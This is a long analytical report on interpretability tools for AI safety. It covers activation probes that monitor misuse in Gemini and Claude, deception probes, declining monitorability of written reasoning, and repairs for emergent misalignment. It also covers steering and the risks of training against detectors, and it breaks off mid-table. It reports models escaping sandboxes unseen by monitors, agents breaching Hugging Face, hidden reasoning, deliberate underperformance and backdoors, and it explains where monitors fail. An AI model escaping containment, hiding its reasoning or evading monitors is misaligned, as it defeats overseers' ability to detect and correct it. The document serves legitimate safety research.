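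Anthropic said in October 2026 that interpretability evidence appeared in all its recent system cards. That would include the card for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September. The statement doesn't show whether the evidence changed any release decisions, because a result can appear in a system card whether it stopped a release, reassured the people who approved it or affected nobody's decision. To distinguish these cases, Anthropic would have to say before the investigation which results would make it delay or retrain the model, and afterwards which of those results it found.

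Anthropic's practice is also an unreliable guide to how OpenAI or Google DeepMind decide what to release. No interpretability finding is publicly known to have played a part in OpenAI's best-known reversal, when it corrected an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering.

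## Can monitors that read a model's activations prevent harm in use?

Developers have mostly built activation monitors from probes, because a probe takes little compute to run and gives a number that software can act on, often before the model has finished replying.

### From labelled examples to a blocked reply

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Security experts supplied labelled examples of short attack requests and of harmless questions that look similar, such as how a famous data breach happened. The team added ordinary chat and coding traffic with personal information removed.

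A developer can also generate labelled examples in bulk. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic did this for its earlier text classifiers. The company wrote a "constitution" that defines harmful and permitted content, and used it to guide the generation of synthetic training data. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the constitution and generate more examples.

The developer then fits the probe to the model's activations on these examples. Kramár and colleagues used activations from one layer in the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simplest probe gives each token j a linear score, w · xⱼ, where xⱼ holds that token's activations.

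The next step is pooling, which turns thousands of token scores into one score for the conversation. The obvious method is to average them:

score = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ.

Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens fails badly on long prompts. Suppose a harmful request takes up 100 tokens, each scoring +10, within 900,000 tokens of harmless code that each score −1. The average is about −0.999, almost the same as for the code alone. In Google DeepMind's tests, a probe that averaged its scores missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones.

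The probe the researchers selected for further tests takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. In the invented example, that result is +10 however long the code is. The probe missed only 3% of long attacks. But a long harmless prompt can contain hundreds of thousands of these runs, and any of them could produce a stray high score. Another probe, which used the highest-scoring single tokens, missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

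The developer then has to choose a threshold, which means deciding how bad each kind of mistake is. Google DeepMind gave a weight of 50 to the error rate on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions, then chose the threshold that minimised the weighted total. These weights make sense if attacks are rare and most users would be annoyed by an interruption, but another developer could reasonably choose different weights and get a different monitor from the same probe.

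When the score passes the threshold, the system can block the request or send it to a slower, more accurate check. A cascade uses two thresholds to let low-scoring requests through, block high-scoring ones, and send the rest to a language model for checking.

Anthropic's newer probe has a harder task, because it scores a reply while the model is still writing it. Its training labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% chance of harm throughout the shared opening. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, avoid this by weighting the error at each token t by

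wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/τ),

where zₜ is the probe's average score over the last 16 tokens, the sum runs over all positions k in the exchange, and τ controls how concentrated the weights are. Tokens with the highest scores get most of the weight, so the probe can score the opening as harmless at almost no penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation costs a lot, which is appropriate because one flag stops the reply.

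Monitoring activations takes little extra computation because the model already produces them. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate text classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. A developer can therefore run a probe on every token of every conversation. However, only the organization or person running the model can do this, and a probe trained on one model's activations won't generally work on another's.

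### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues compared their probes with text classifiers, which were Gemini models instructed to judge each prompt. All figures in the table are error rates, so lower is better.

| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
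| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 2.21% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 25.5% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 3.71% |
| Probe that averages all tokens | 1.05% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.18% |

The selected probe caught as many short attacks as Flash and more of the long ones, but it flagged ordinary prompts more than twice as often. It also missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, against 14% for Flash. Flash and Pro both had a lower weighted error than any of the probes, so the paper's main results don't support its description, in places, of the probes as better than the language models. The uncertainty is wide enough that "comparable", which the paper also uses, seems the right word, and that is still impressive for a monitor that costs less than a ten-thousandth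 as much as the language models.

A cascade that combined the probe with Flash, referring about 8% of prompts to Flash, made fewer errors than either alone. Another version outperformed Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap here too.

These findings informed the probes that Google has since put into Gemini products. The published error rates come from test sets, so they don't measure how the probes perform on live traffic. They also cover only what users send, not Gemini's replies. Monitors perform worse against adversaries who adapt to them, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little to change this.

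### Anthropic's probe for Claude

Anthropic's system covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange. If the score is high enough, a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, giving the probe's score 55% of the weight.

Anthropic tested this system in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025. In a shadow deployment, a monitor processes real traffic but its verdicts don't affect users. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Cunningham and colleagues also compared it with three systems that used only text classifiers. They paid people to try to defeat each system and counted a serious failure whenever one attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

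| System | Computing cost | Serious failures found | Live traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous generation: separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

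The new system, which includes a probe, uses about an eighth as much compute as two text classifiers in sequence. It refused less traffic than the older system in Anthropic's headline comparison, which refused 0.38%, but more than two of the text-only systems in the table.

The evidence on robustness is weaker than it looks. At the failure rate of the two text classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7 serious failures, and the difference between that and the one found could easily be luck. Attackers also faced somewhat different questions and rewards in different rounds. But Anthropic has a second reason for confidence, which is that nobody found an attack on the new system that drew detailed answers to all eight questions in 1,736 hours of trying.

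A separate test better shows what the probe itself adds. Cunningham and colleagues ran several monitors on about 7,000 recorded attempts to get weapons information, setting each to flag 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations. The probe did almost as well as the Haiku classifier. Together they did substantially better than either alone, and better than a pair of text classifiers. The scores of the probe and the classifier were also less correlated than those of the two text classifiers. This is the kind of de-correlated signal that Nanda hopes for, found in a comparison with a strong alternative. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

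On its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did, so it may work best alongside a classifier. Booth writes in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic has since moved from shadow testing to using probes as guardrails, which flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user.

### Rare harms and false alarms

Goodfire sells monitors to other companies. It lists an October 2025 deployment with Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, that uses sparse autoencoder features to detect personal information. A hypothetical monitor of this kind might have a recall of 94%, meaning that it flags 94% of bad sessions, and a false-positive rate of 8.7%, meaning that it also flags 8.7% of harmless ones. Raising its threshold would lower both figures, for example to 93% and 5.5%.

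Either pair sounds good, but how useful the alerts are depends on how rare the bad sessions are. Let π be the share of sessions that are bad, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. The share of alerts that are real is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Suppose 100 sessions in a million are bad. With 94% recall and 8.7% false positives, the monitor catches 94 of them and also flags about 87,000 harmless sessions. About one alert in 930 is real, or one in 590 with the other pair of figures. At two minutes per alert, a person would need about 2,900 hours to find the 94 bad sessions. Blocking every flagged session would interrupt one harmless session in eleven or twelve.

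A monitor like this is therefore useful mainly for selecting which sessions to send to a better check. Suppose the developer wants half of the final alerts to be real, and the better check recognises 90% of the bad sessions that reach it. That leaves about 85 real alerts, so the check can wrongly confirm only about 85 of the 87,000 false ones, which requires a false-positive rate below 0.1%. If the developer accepts one real alert in ten, a rate of 0.9% is enough. In both cases overall recall falls to about 85%, because both the monitor and the check have to flag a session.

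The developer has to measure that false-positive rate on the sessions the probe flags, not on ordinary traffic, because the probe's false alarms are the harmless sessions that look most like bad ones. In the Gemini tests, Flash flagged 0.3% of ordinary prompts but 14% of harmless security questions. If a check confirmed 14% of the probe's false alarms, about 12,000 would remain, and only about one in 150 final alerts would be real.

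By Anthropic's figures, its probe passes about 55,000 of every million exchanges to the next stage, and the full system refuses about 500. If 100 of the million were dangerous and the system caught them all, one refusal in five would be correct. If only ten were dangerous, it would be one in fifty. Nobody knows how many are dangerous, but a developer might accept either rate because the system refuses so few exchanges.

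Rates per session and per exchange aren't interchangeable. If errors were independent, a monitor that wrongly flags 0.05% of exchanges would wrongly flag about 1% of 20-exchange sessions. A buyer comparing two monitors has to check which unit each vendor used.

### Probes for deception

The Gemini and Claude probes are designed to detect misuse, which an expert can usually label by reading what a person asks for or what the model gives them. Deception by the model is harder to label, because the same false statement could be a lie or a mistake, depending on what the model represents as true.

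Researchers can get around this by telling or training a model to lie. But a probe trained on such examples might detect the instruction to lie, or the tone of role-play, instead of deception. A probe trained on deliberate falsehoods about geography could also miss the purchasing assistant's false reasons for choosing Ostrel. If training has led the assistant to represent Ostrel internally as the better supplier, there may be no lie for any probe to detect.

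*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that internal lie detectors are still worth trying. A text monitor has to be capable enough to supervise the model, and it can't use knowledge that the model has but doesn't express. A probe uses the model's own representations, so it might become more informative as the model becomes more capable. This is a good reason to expect that internal lie detectors could work, provided the probe has learned to detect lying.

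Some results are encouraging. According to Kramár and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Goldowsky-Dill and others shows that linear probes can detect deceptive intent. *Rogue AI Agents: Is Surface-Level Monitoring Enough?* mentions that deception probes did well in work by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, on models that underperform on purpose. These results don't settle whether activations would add anything for a company that already has strong external monitoring, a question the essay also raises.

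The main worry is that probes may not work in new settings. Even with expert labels and a well-defined topic, some of Google DeepMind's probes failed almost completely when the prompts became longer. A deception probe has to generalize further, from staged lies to whatever a real model might conceal, and its developer may have no genuine examples to test it on.

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues tested how well monitors work on data that differs from their original examples, using nine tasks that involve analysing a model's written reasoning, for example to predict its next actions. GPT-5.2, which monitored by reading the text, did not perform well on the new data. Probes often did better, but so did TF-IDF, an old technique that scores documents by how often they use distinctive words and needs no access to activations. The probes and TF-IDF were also trained on labelled data, while GPT-5.2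 saw few examples or none, so some of the probes' advantage may come from training rather than from access to activations.

A probe for an agent's actions avoids part of the labelling problem, since a log records which tools the agent used. *Rogue AI Agents and the Call for White-Box Monitoring* describes probes that predict an agent's tool calls and how risky they are. The useful features concerned passwords, authentication and account access. A warning before the agent acts lets software hold the action until somebody approves it. However, features like these probably reflect what the task is about, so an honest administrator's agent and a malicious one would both activate them. The essay presents the probes as an extra signal and doesn't suggest that they would have caught a recent deception incident at AISI.

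### Reading the written reasoning instead

For misaligned behaviour, the main alternative to a probe is a language model that reads the agent's written reasoning along with its actions. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that this works better than reading the actions alone, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. This kind of monitor has a big advantage over a probe because a developer can prompt it to flag anything that looks unauthorised, without labelled examples of that particular offence.

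The approach is becoming less reliable, though. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 gives several of the figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a previous best of about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

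AISI also asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to limit what an agent can reach. The monitor read only the agent's actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes refusals, and the model refused to try in 64% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

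Results like these make activation monitors more attractive, because all of a model's computation uses activations, including any reasoning it doesn't write down. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes what appears to be OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra. According to that assessment, OpenAI expects soon to have much less confidence in detecting many forms of misbehaviour if the decline continues, and it is investigating activation monitoring as one alternative.

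The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, judged in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026) that interpretability methods could one day replace monitoring of a model's written reasoning but were not yet good enough to do so. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) similarly concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. A probe on the model's activations could still catch some cases missed by a monitor that reads only the written reasoning. The most useful test would be to repeat the sandbox escapes with a probe added to the monitor and count how many more it catches at the same rate of false alarms.

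OpenAI already uses activation probes and language model monitors together. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a system the company made public on 29 October 2026. Activation probes first screen an agent's activity, with thresholds set low to catch as much as possible. A language model then reads the reasoning and actions in whatever the probes flag, and an investigating agent examines anything that still looks suspicious.

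OpenAI also sends that reader a random 5% of the activity that the probes let through because, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the company is still assessing whether its probes detect unknown forms of misalignment. This is a sensible precaution, but a slow way to find rare failures. If the probes let through a million sessions, 20 of them serious cases, the sample would contain one serious case on average, and about a third of the time it would contain none.

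For its frontier training runs and its internal use of Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI has the language model read everything rather than letting probes decide what it can skip. This is some of OpenAI's most sensitive work. NDTV Profit attributes the choice to how sensitive the probes are, though that may not be the full explanation.

### Counting harm averted

According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), monitoring can prevent harm by triggering automated safeguards or human review, though the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. Unlike an audit finding, an automatic block doesn't require persuading anyone to act, so a is close to 1 in the formula for reduced harm. But e, the share of the loss that the action removes, could be small if the user finds the same information elsewhere or tries another model.

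The published figures on Claude's monitor cover how much traffic it flagged, what it cost and how well it resisted attack. To estimate the harm it averted, Anthropic would also need to know how many of the 500 refusals per million exchanges stopped someone who really intended harm, and how far that person would otherwise have got. Experts could roughly estimate the first number by reading a sample of the refusals. The second is much harder to estimate, and for weapons it may depend on a handful of people among many millions of users. Randomised trials could help with more common harms.

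OpenAI has come closer to describing harm that monitoring could have averted. In July 2026, its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had no monitors for misaligned behaviour running on those tests. It later replayed the recorded behaviour through its new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes the company's belief that this "would have given our responders time to interrupt the activity". That seems plausible given 30 hours, but OpenAI was reconstructing an incident it had already studied, and Diario TI notes that it has published no independent validation.

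There is also one real case, from September, in which a model in training reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and in response OpenAI paused its frontier training while it strengthened the containment. The monitoring may well have prevented something worse. But the probes may have had no part in it, because OpenAI does not use them on frontier training runs under the arrangement it described the following month. Other safeguards make it even harder to tell how much the probes help. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes overlapping layers of protection, including sandboxes and network barriers, so that no single one has to work every time. To find out what the probes contribute, OpenAI would have to record which layer raised each alert first, and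 whether another would have raised it in time.

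## When a tool finds the cause of a problem, does the repair hold?

A repair tries to remove a flaw, whereas a monitor leaves it in place and tries to catch its effects. In the formula for reduced harm, e is the share of the loss that a repair removes. Researchers usually measure e soon after the repair, with the same kind of prompts that exposed the flaw, so the measured value can be higher than the value in use. A repair can also damage the model's other abilities, and sometimes an ordinary prompt, filter or round of retraining would have worked as well.

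### The feature behind emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment. It occurs when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely.

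In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause in the model's activations. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on a middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran the model on 44 prompts before and after several kinds of harmful fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialised dataset), picked out 1,000 features whose activity had risen, and steered with each one. Ten had strong effects, making the original model misbehave when added and the misaligned versions behave better when subtracted. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature.

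Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, including villains. A villain is more likely to write bad code, so fine-tuning on bad code strengthens the villain character, including its other habits. The steering results support this, although no single feature reproduced the full mix of misbehaviour in any fine-tuned model. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open-weight models. Steering with individual features made aligned models misbehave up to 62% of the time and returned misaligned models to nearly normal behaviour.

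The feature also gave an earlier warning than the model's answers did. When OpenAI's researchers mixed good and bad training examples, the feature became more active at 5% bad examples, while misaligned answers appeared only somewhere between 25% and 75%. A developer who knew which feature to watch could use this to reject a dataset that standard tests would pass.

The repair was ordinary fine-tuning. After training on about 120 examples of secure code, the model gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time. A similar amount of correct health advice brought the rate down to 0.5%. The repair didn't require knowing about the toxic persona feature, and a developer who had seen the malicious answers would probably have tried training on good examples anyway. Wang and colleagues add that their case was fairly easy, because they already knew about the misbehaviour, could reproduce it at will, and were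 looking for the effects of a short, narrow round of training.

### Does the flaw stay away?

A quick recovery can be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models also seemed to recover almost at once after training on a few good examples, mostly because the training replies differed in length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then realign them.

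In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether repaired models still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad training data. For models trained on insecure code, one such prompt included an instruction to format every answer as Python code, even when the question wasn't about code.

| Attempted repair | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | With a cue from training |
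| --- | --- | --- |
| Diluting the data: 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat (GPT-4o) | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Retraining afterwards on 10,000 ordinary chats (GPT-4o) | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Rewriting the training prompts so that the user asks for insecure code for teaching (GPT-4.1) | Near zero | 7.1% |

All three models would pass a standard test, but the retrained model is far better than the other two, and its remaining 0.41% may be an acceptable risk for many uses. Dilution mostly taught the model when to misbehave, which matters because any bad examples that slip through in real training are mixed with much more good data.

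A developer may also be able to avoid the problem by stopping training sooner. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models master the narrow task before they become misaligned. In one example, a model was misaligned after 40 steps of training on insecure code, but stopping at step 8 preserved its performance on the task and its good behaviour. In harder cases, stopping at 75–87% of full progress on the task still produced an aligned model. Early stopping needs no interpretability tool, but it only helps when someone can still redo the training.

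### Changing the training data

Interpretability is more useful when nobody knows which examples caused a problem. In the filtering project that cut one harmful behaviour by 63%, Goodfire also used its probes to identify whole data sources to leave out, which raised the reduction to 84%. People or a language model could instead read the data and remove anything that looks bad, but they can miss examples that look harmless and have a harmful effect in combination. A probe could plausibly do better, but a fair comparison would require both methods to remove the same amount of data.

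Vetter and colleagues traced their misalignment features to a collection of one million web documents and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. A developer might filter out such stories, but would have to train a new model without them to learn whether that helps.

Changing the original training data can have lasting effects. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes models that became better aligned because of the data used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The models generally kept the same level of alignment after further training on nearly 1.9 million harmless conversations, which is a stricter test of permanence than most repairs get. This approach is expensive because the developer has to restart training from the beginning.

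### Steering in use and during training

Anthropic's persona vectors (2025) are steering directions for character traits such as sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a program can extract a vector from only a written description of the trait. The obvious use is to subtract the vector while the model answers a prompt.

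The less obvious use is preventative steering, in which the developer adds the unwanted trait during fine-tuning. Suppose the training data would push a model towards making things up. If the developer adds a "hallucination" vector to the activations at every training step, the model can fit the data without learning to hallucinate, because the vector already supplies that tendency. The developer then removes the vector before deployment.

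Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, compared the two uses of steering by teaching a small open model 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. Learning new facts can encourage hallucination because a model can't easily distinguish a true statement it has never seen from an invented one. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from 6% to 93% but made the model hallucinate more. Steering the model during use brought hallucinations back to their original level but cut accuracy to 37% and substantially damaged general knowledge. Preventative steering achieved the same reduction with 79% accuracy and almost no loss of general knowledge. It clearly worked better here, although the model still failed to learn about one in seven of the facts it would have learned through ordinary fine-tuning.

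A later test found side effects that a check of general knowledge would miss. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models on data that encouraged either hallucination or sycophancy, varying the amount of preventative steering. They also measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. The table shows the results for hallucination, with no steering and with the strongest steering.

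| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded | Hallucination score left after steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 70.0% |

Steering against hallucination did more to restore refusals than to reduce hallucination. The fine-tuning data had apparently weakened the models' refusals, and the steering may have undone much of that damage. This side effect was welcome but unintended. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less reassuring side effects. On Llama, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, and the larger Qwen model improved on one safety test but got worse on another.

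Tang and colleagues suppressed the target traits much less than Chen and Arditi did, possibly because they steered a single layer while Chen and Arditi steered every layer. Tang and colleagues also used data that strongly encouraged the trait, and ran each setting only once.

Steering vectors also often lose their effect on tasks that are similar but not identical to the original examples, according to Barez and colleagues, which suggests that some vectors capture surface patterns. A vector that stops the purchasing assistant from favouring Ostrel when it compares desks might do little when it drafts a contract. Barez and colleagues recommend using steering alongside other changes, not as a safety measure on its own. They note that prompting often works better than more invasive white-box methods, though models can lose track of instructions in long conversations and attackers can bypass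 them.

Inoculation prompting is a simple counterpart to preventative steering. The developer adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples and removes it afterwards. The instruction is meant to account for the bad behaviour, so that the model's character doesn't change. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found no significant loss of knowledge or reasoning compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and harmful answers increased slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. But Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless instructions, including one to be "maximally truth-seeking", could bring the misalignment back. Preventative steering needs the same kind of test, with prompts that resemble the original training data.

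### Erasing a concept or editing a fact

A developer may want to remove knowledge from a model, such as how to make a biological toxin. Ordinary fine-tuning tends to teach the model not to express the knowledge, and later training can bring it back. PISCES, a 2025 method that Barez and colleagues describe, edits specific weights directly. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find features related to the concept, finds the columns of the weight matrices that write those features into the activations, and rewrites those columns with the features reversed. Accuracy on the erased subject falls almost to chance, while the model keeps its general abilities and loses less of its other knowledge than it does under the comparison methods.

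A straightforward alternative is to keep the knowledge out of the training data. Barez and colleagues cite models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on filtered data, that still resisted relearning after 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Filtering requires training a new model, whereas PISCES works on an existing one. Neither method can stop a model from looking up the missing information online.

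ROME, an early knowledge-editing method, first finds where the model stores the association that the developer wants to change. It adds noise to the prompt so that the model no longer gives the usual answer, then restores the original activations one layer at a time. ROME then makes a small change to the weights in the layer that best brings the answer back. Barez and colleagues say that ROME and its successor MEMIT substantially damaged models' general capabilities, while newer methods such as AlphaEdit and CrispEdit have largely reduced the damage. Better editing also makes it easier to plant false information without being noticed.

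One example is a model that reveals an administrator's password after a secret trigger. The editing method ROME could remove the association, but changing the password would be quicker and would work even if the edit failed. Editing makes more sense when nobody can change the unwanted fact and a simple output filter can't detect it.

### Rewarding a model through its own features

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts et al., 2026) describes the Goodfire project behind the reported 58% reduction in hallucinations. As Gemma 3 12B answers a factual question, one probe picks out each checkable claim and another estimates the chance that it is false. If the chance is high, the model must either keep, retract or correct the claim. Two more probes score the retraction or correction, and training uses these scores as rewards to make good retractions and corrections more likely.

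A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had supplied the labels for the probes by checking claims on the web. Using it to grade the first 300 steps of training would have cost an estimated $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for the probes. A cheaper black-box alternative was to ask Gemma to rate its own corrections. When choosing among 256 candidates, the probes got nearly 15 percentage points more of the corrections right than Gemma's own ratings did.

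Only part of the 58% reduction is a lasting change to the model. Of every 100 hallucinations in the original model's answers, 10 disappeared because training changed how it normally writes. Another 35 disappeared because corrections appeared in the text as the model wrote, which seems to have made it more careful in the rest of the answer. The model fixed or retracted another 13. The last two benefits require running the probes and the correction step whenever the model is used, with 32 attempts at each correction. A customer who took only the retrained weights would get a 10% reduction. The original Gemma achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the probes and visible corrections but no retraining.

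Scores on most benchmarks of other abilities barely changed, but the score on a test of general knowledge fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, so Goodfire's advertised "no degradation" is slightly too strong. The model didn't reduce its errors by making fewer claims, at least when it wrote without corrections. Gemini supplied the original labels and also graded the final results, so any consistent mistakes it makes could affect both, although the researchers also checked samples by hand.

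### Does training on a detector spoil it?

Suppose a developer penalises the purchasing assistant whenever a probe detects a preference for Ostrel. The assistant can avoid the penalty by judging bids fairly or by representing the preference in a way the probe doesn't detect, and the probe's score falls in both cases. Some safety researchers call this kind of training "the most forbidden technique". *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* applies the warning to Goodfire's plans, arguing that training against an interpretability tool eventually degrades the tool.

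There is some evidence for this. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried to prevent emergent misalignment by penalising a small set of features that cause it:

total loss = task loss + λ · Σₖ max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)²

Here zₖ is the activity of feature k in the model being trained, zₖ⁰ is its activity in a frozen copy of the original, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For features that misalignment strengthens, the penalty applies only when training increases their activity. For features that misalignment weakens, it applies only when training reduces their activity. Across six subjects, this cut misalignment by 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the intended task fell by about 4%. The researchers report a better balance than they got from inoculation prompts or preventative steering. But when they trained for much longer, the misalignment came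 back, apparently through other features or layers.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* accepts that simple versions of training against a probe fail in this way. The company's answer is to avoid working against what the model learns from the data. In the hallucination project, the reward probes ran on the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma as it processed the trained model's text. The trained model couldn't alter those activations directly, so it could fool the probes only by writing something misleading. After training, the probes worked equally well for choosing corrections when they ran on the trained model's own activations. This is good evidence for one behaviour and 360 steps of training, but Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that more training might change the result. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that either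 outcome is possible.

Nanda offers a possible explanation in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*. Training usually finds the easiest way to improve the score, so a detector only has to be harder to evade than the good behaviour is to learn. Retracting a doubtful claim is fairly easy to learn. In BLOCK-EM, training on the data still rewarded bad advice, which may have favoured ways around the penalty. Nanda is more worried about repeatedly retraining a probe during training, because this might eventually produce a model that no probe can read.

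A commenter on Nanda's essay objects that developers need a detector they haven't trained against. If they train only on behaviour, they can still check the model's reasoning and activations for a hidden problem. If they also train on activations, a clean reading might only mean that the problem has become harder to see. The commenter also expects companies to adopt a useful technique unless somebody has proved it harmful. Nanda replies that activations can be examined in more than one way, so other tools might still work after one probe fails. Nanda also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as the final check. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* accepts the warning for straightforward use on language models but defends research into other versions.

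Goodfire proposes keeping some detectors out of training. A developer could train with fast tools, such as sparse autoencoders, and save slower ones, such as activation oracles, for a final check. The company calls this hypothetical and admits that tools built on the same assumptions about how models represent things could fail together. The final check also stops being independent if a developer keeps retraining until the model passes, because the developer has then used the check to select the model. Swapping the suppliers' names would independently test the purchasing assistant, but no such test exists for a flaw that a model shows only when nobody is checking. Nanda lists two experiments that would help. One is to train against a probe and then see whether activation oracles still work. The other is to train against a frozen probe and then see whether a newly trained probe can still find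 the flaw.

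## Which risks can the tools catch, and which lie beyond them?

Audits, monitors and repairs that use interpretability all start from a signal inside the model, and some harms leave no signal there. For those harms, no interpretability tool, however good, changes the chance that somebody detects the problem in time (d in the formula for reduced harm).

### Four conditions

A tool can catch a risk from inside a model only if the model represents the cause, meaning that its activations differ consistently between cases where the cause is present and cases where it isn't. The purchasing assistant's preference for Ostrel probably meets this condition, since something in the network turns the supplier's name into a recommendation. But if the company overpays because a clerk typed the wrong price into a bid, nothing in the activations marks the price as wrong.

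Somebody also has to know what to look for, as anyone building a probe must, or recognise it when a tool turns it up.

The signal then has to appear on the inputs that somebody examines. Even with a perfect tool, an audit of office orders can't reveal a preference that the assistant shows only in hospital orders. A monitor that runs on only some of the traffic has the same limitation.

Timing also matters. If a probe reacts while the assistant is choosing a supplier, there is time to stop the order, but it may be too late if the probe reacts only when the assistant later invents a reason for its choice.

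The table applies these conditions to ten risks. "Supported" means researchers have shown a tool detecting the problem in conditions reasonably close to use. "Plausible" means the conditions could hold, but the evidence is limited or comes from staged cases. "Out of reach" means at least one condition fails for a reason that a better tool wouldn't fix. A favourable rating doesn't mean the tool outperforms other methods.

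| Risk | Verdict | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests for dangerous help | Supported | Experts can label examples, and the model reads every request |
| Hidden objectives and backdoors | Plausible | Tools find some planted ones, but a backdoor may show nothing until its trigger appears |
| Unspoken test recognition | Supported | Tools detect signs of it, and suppressing it changes behaviour |
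| Deliberate underperformance | Plausible | Probes do well in experiments, but genuine examples are scarce |
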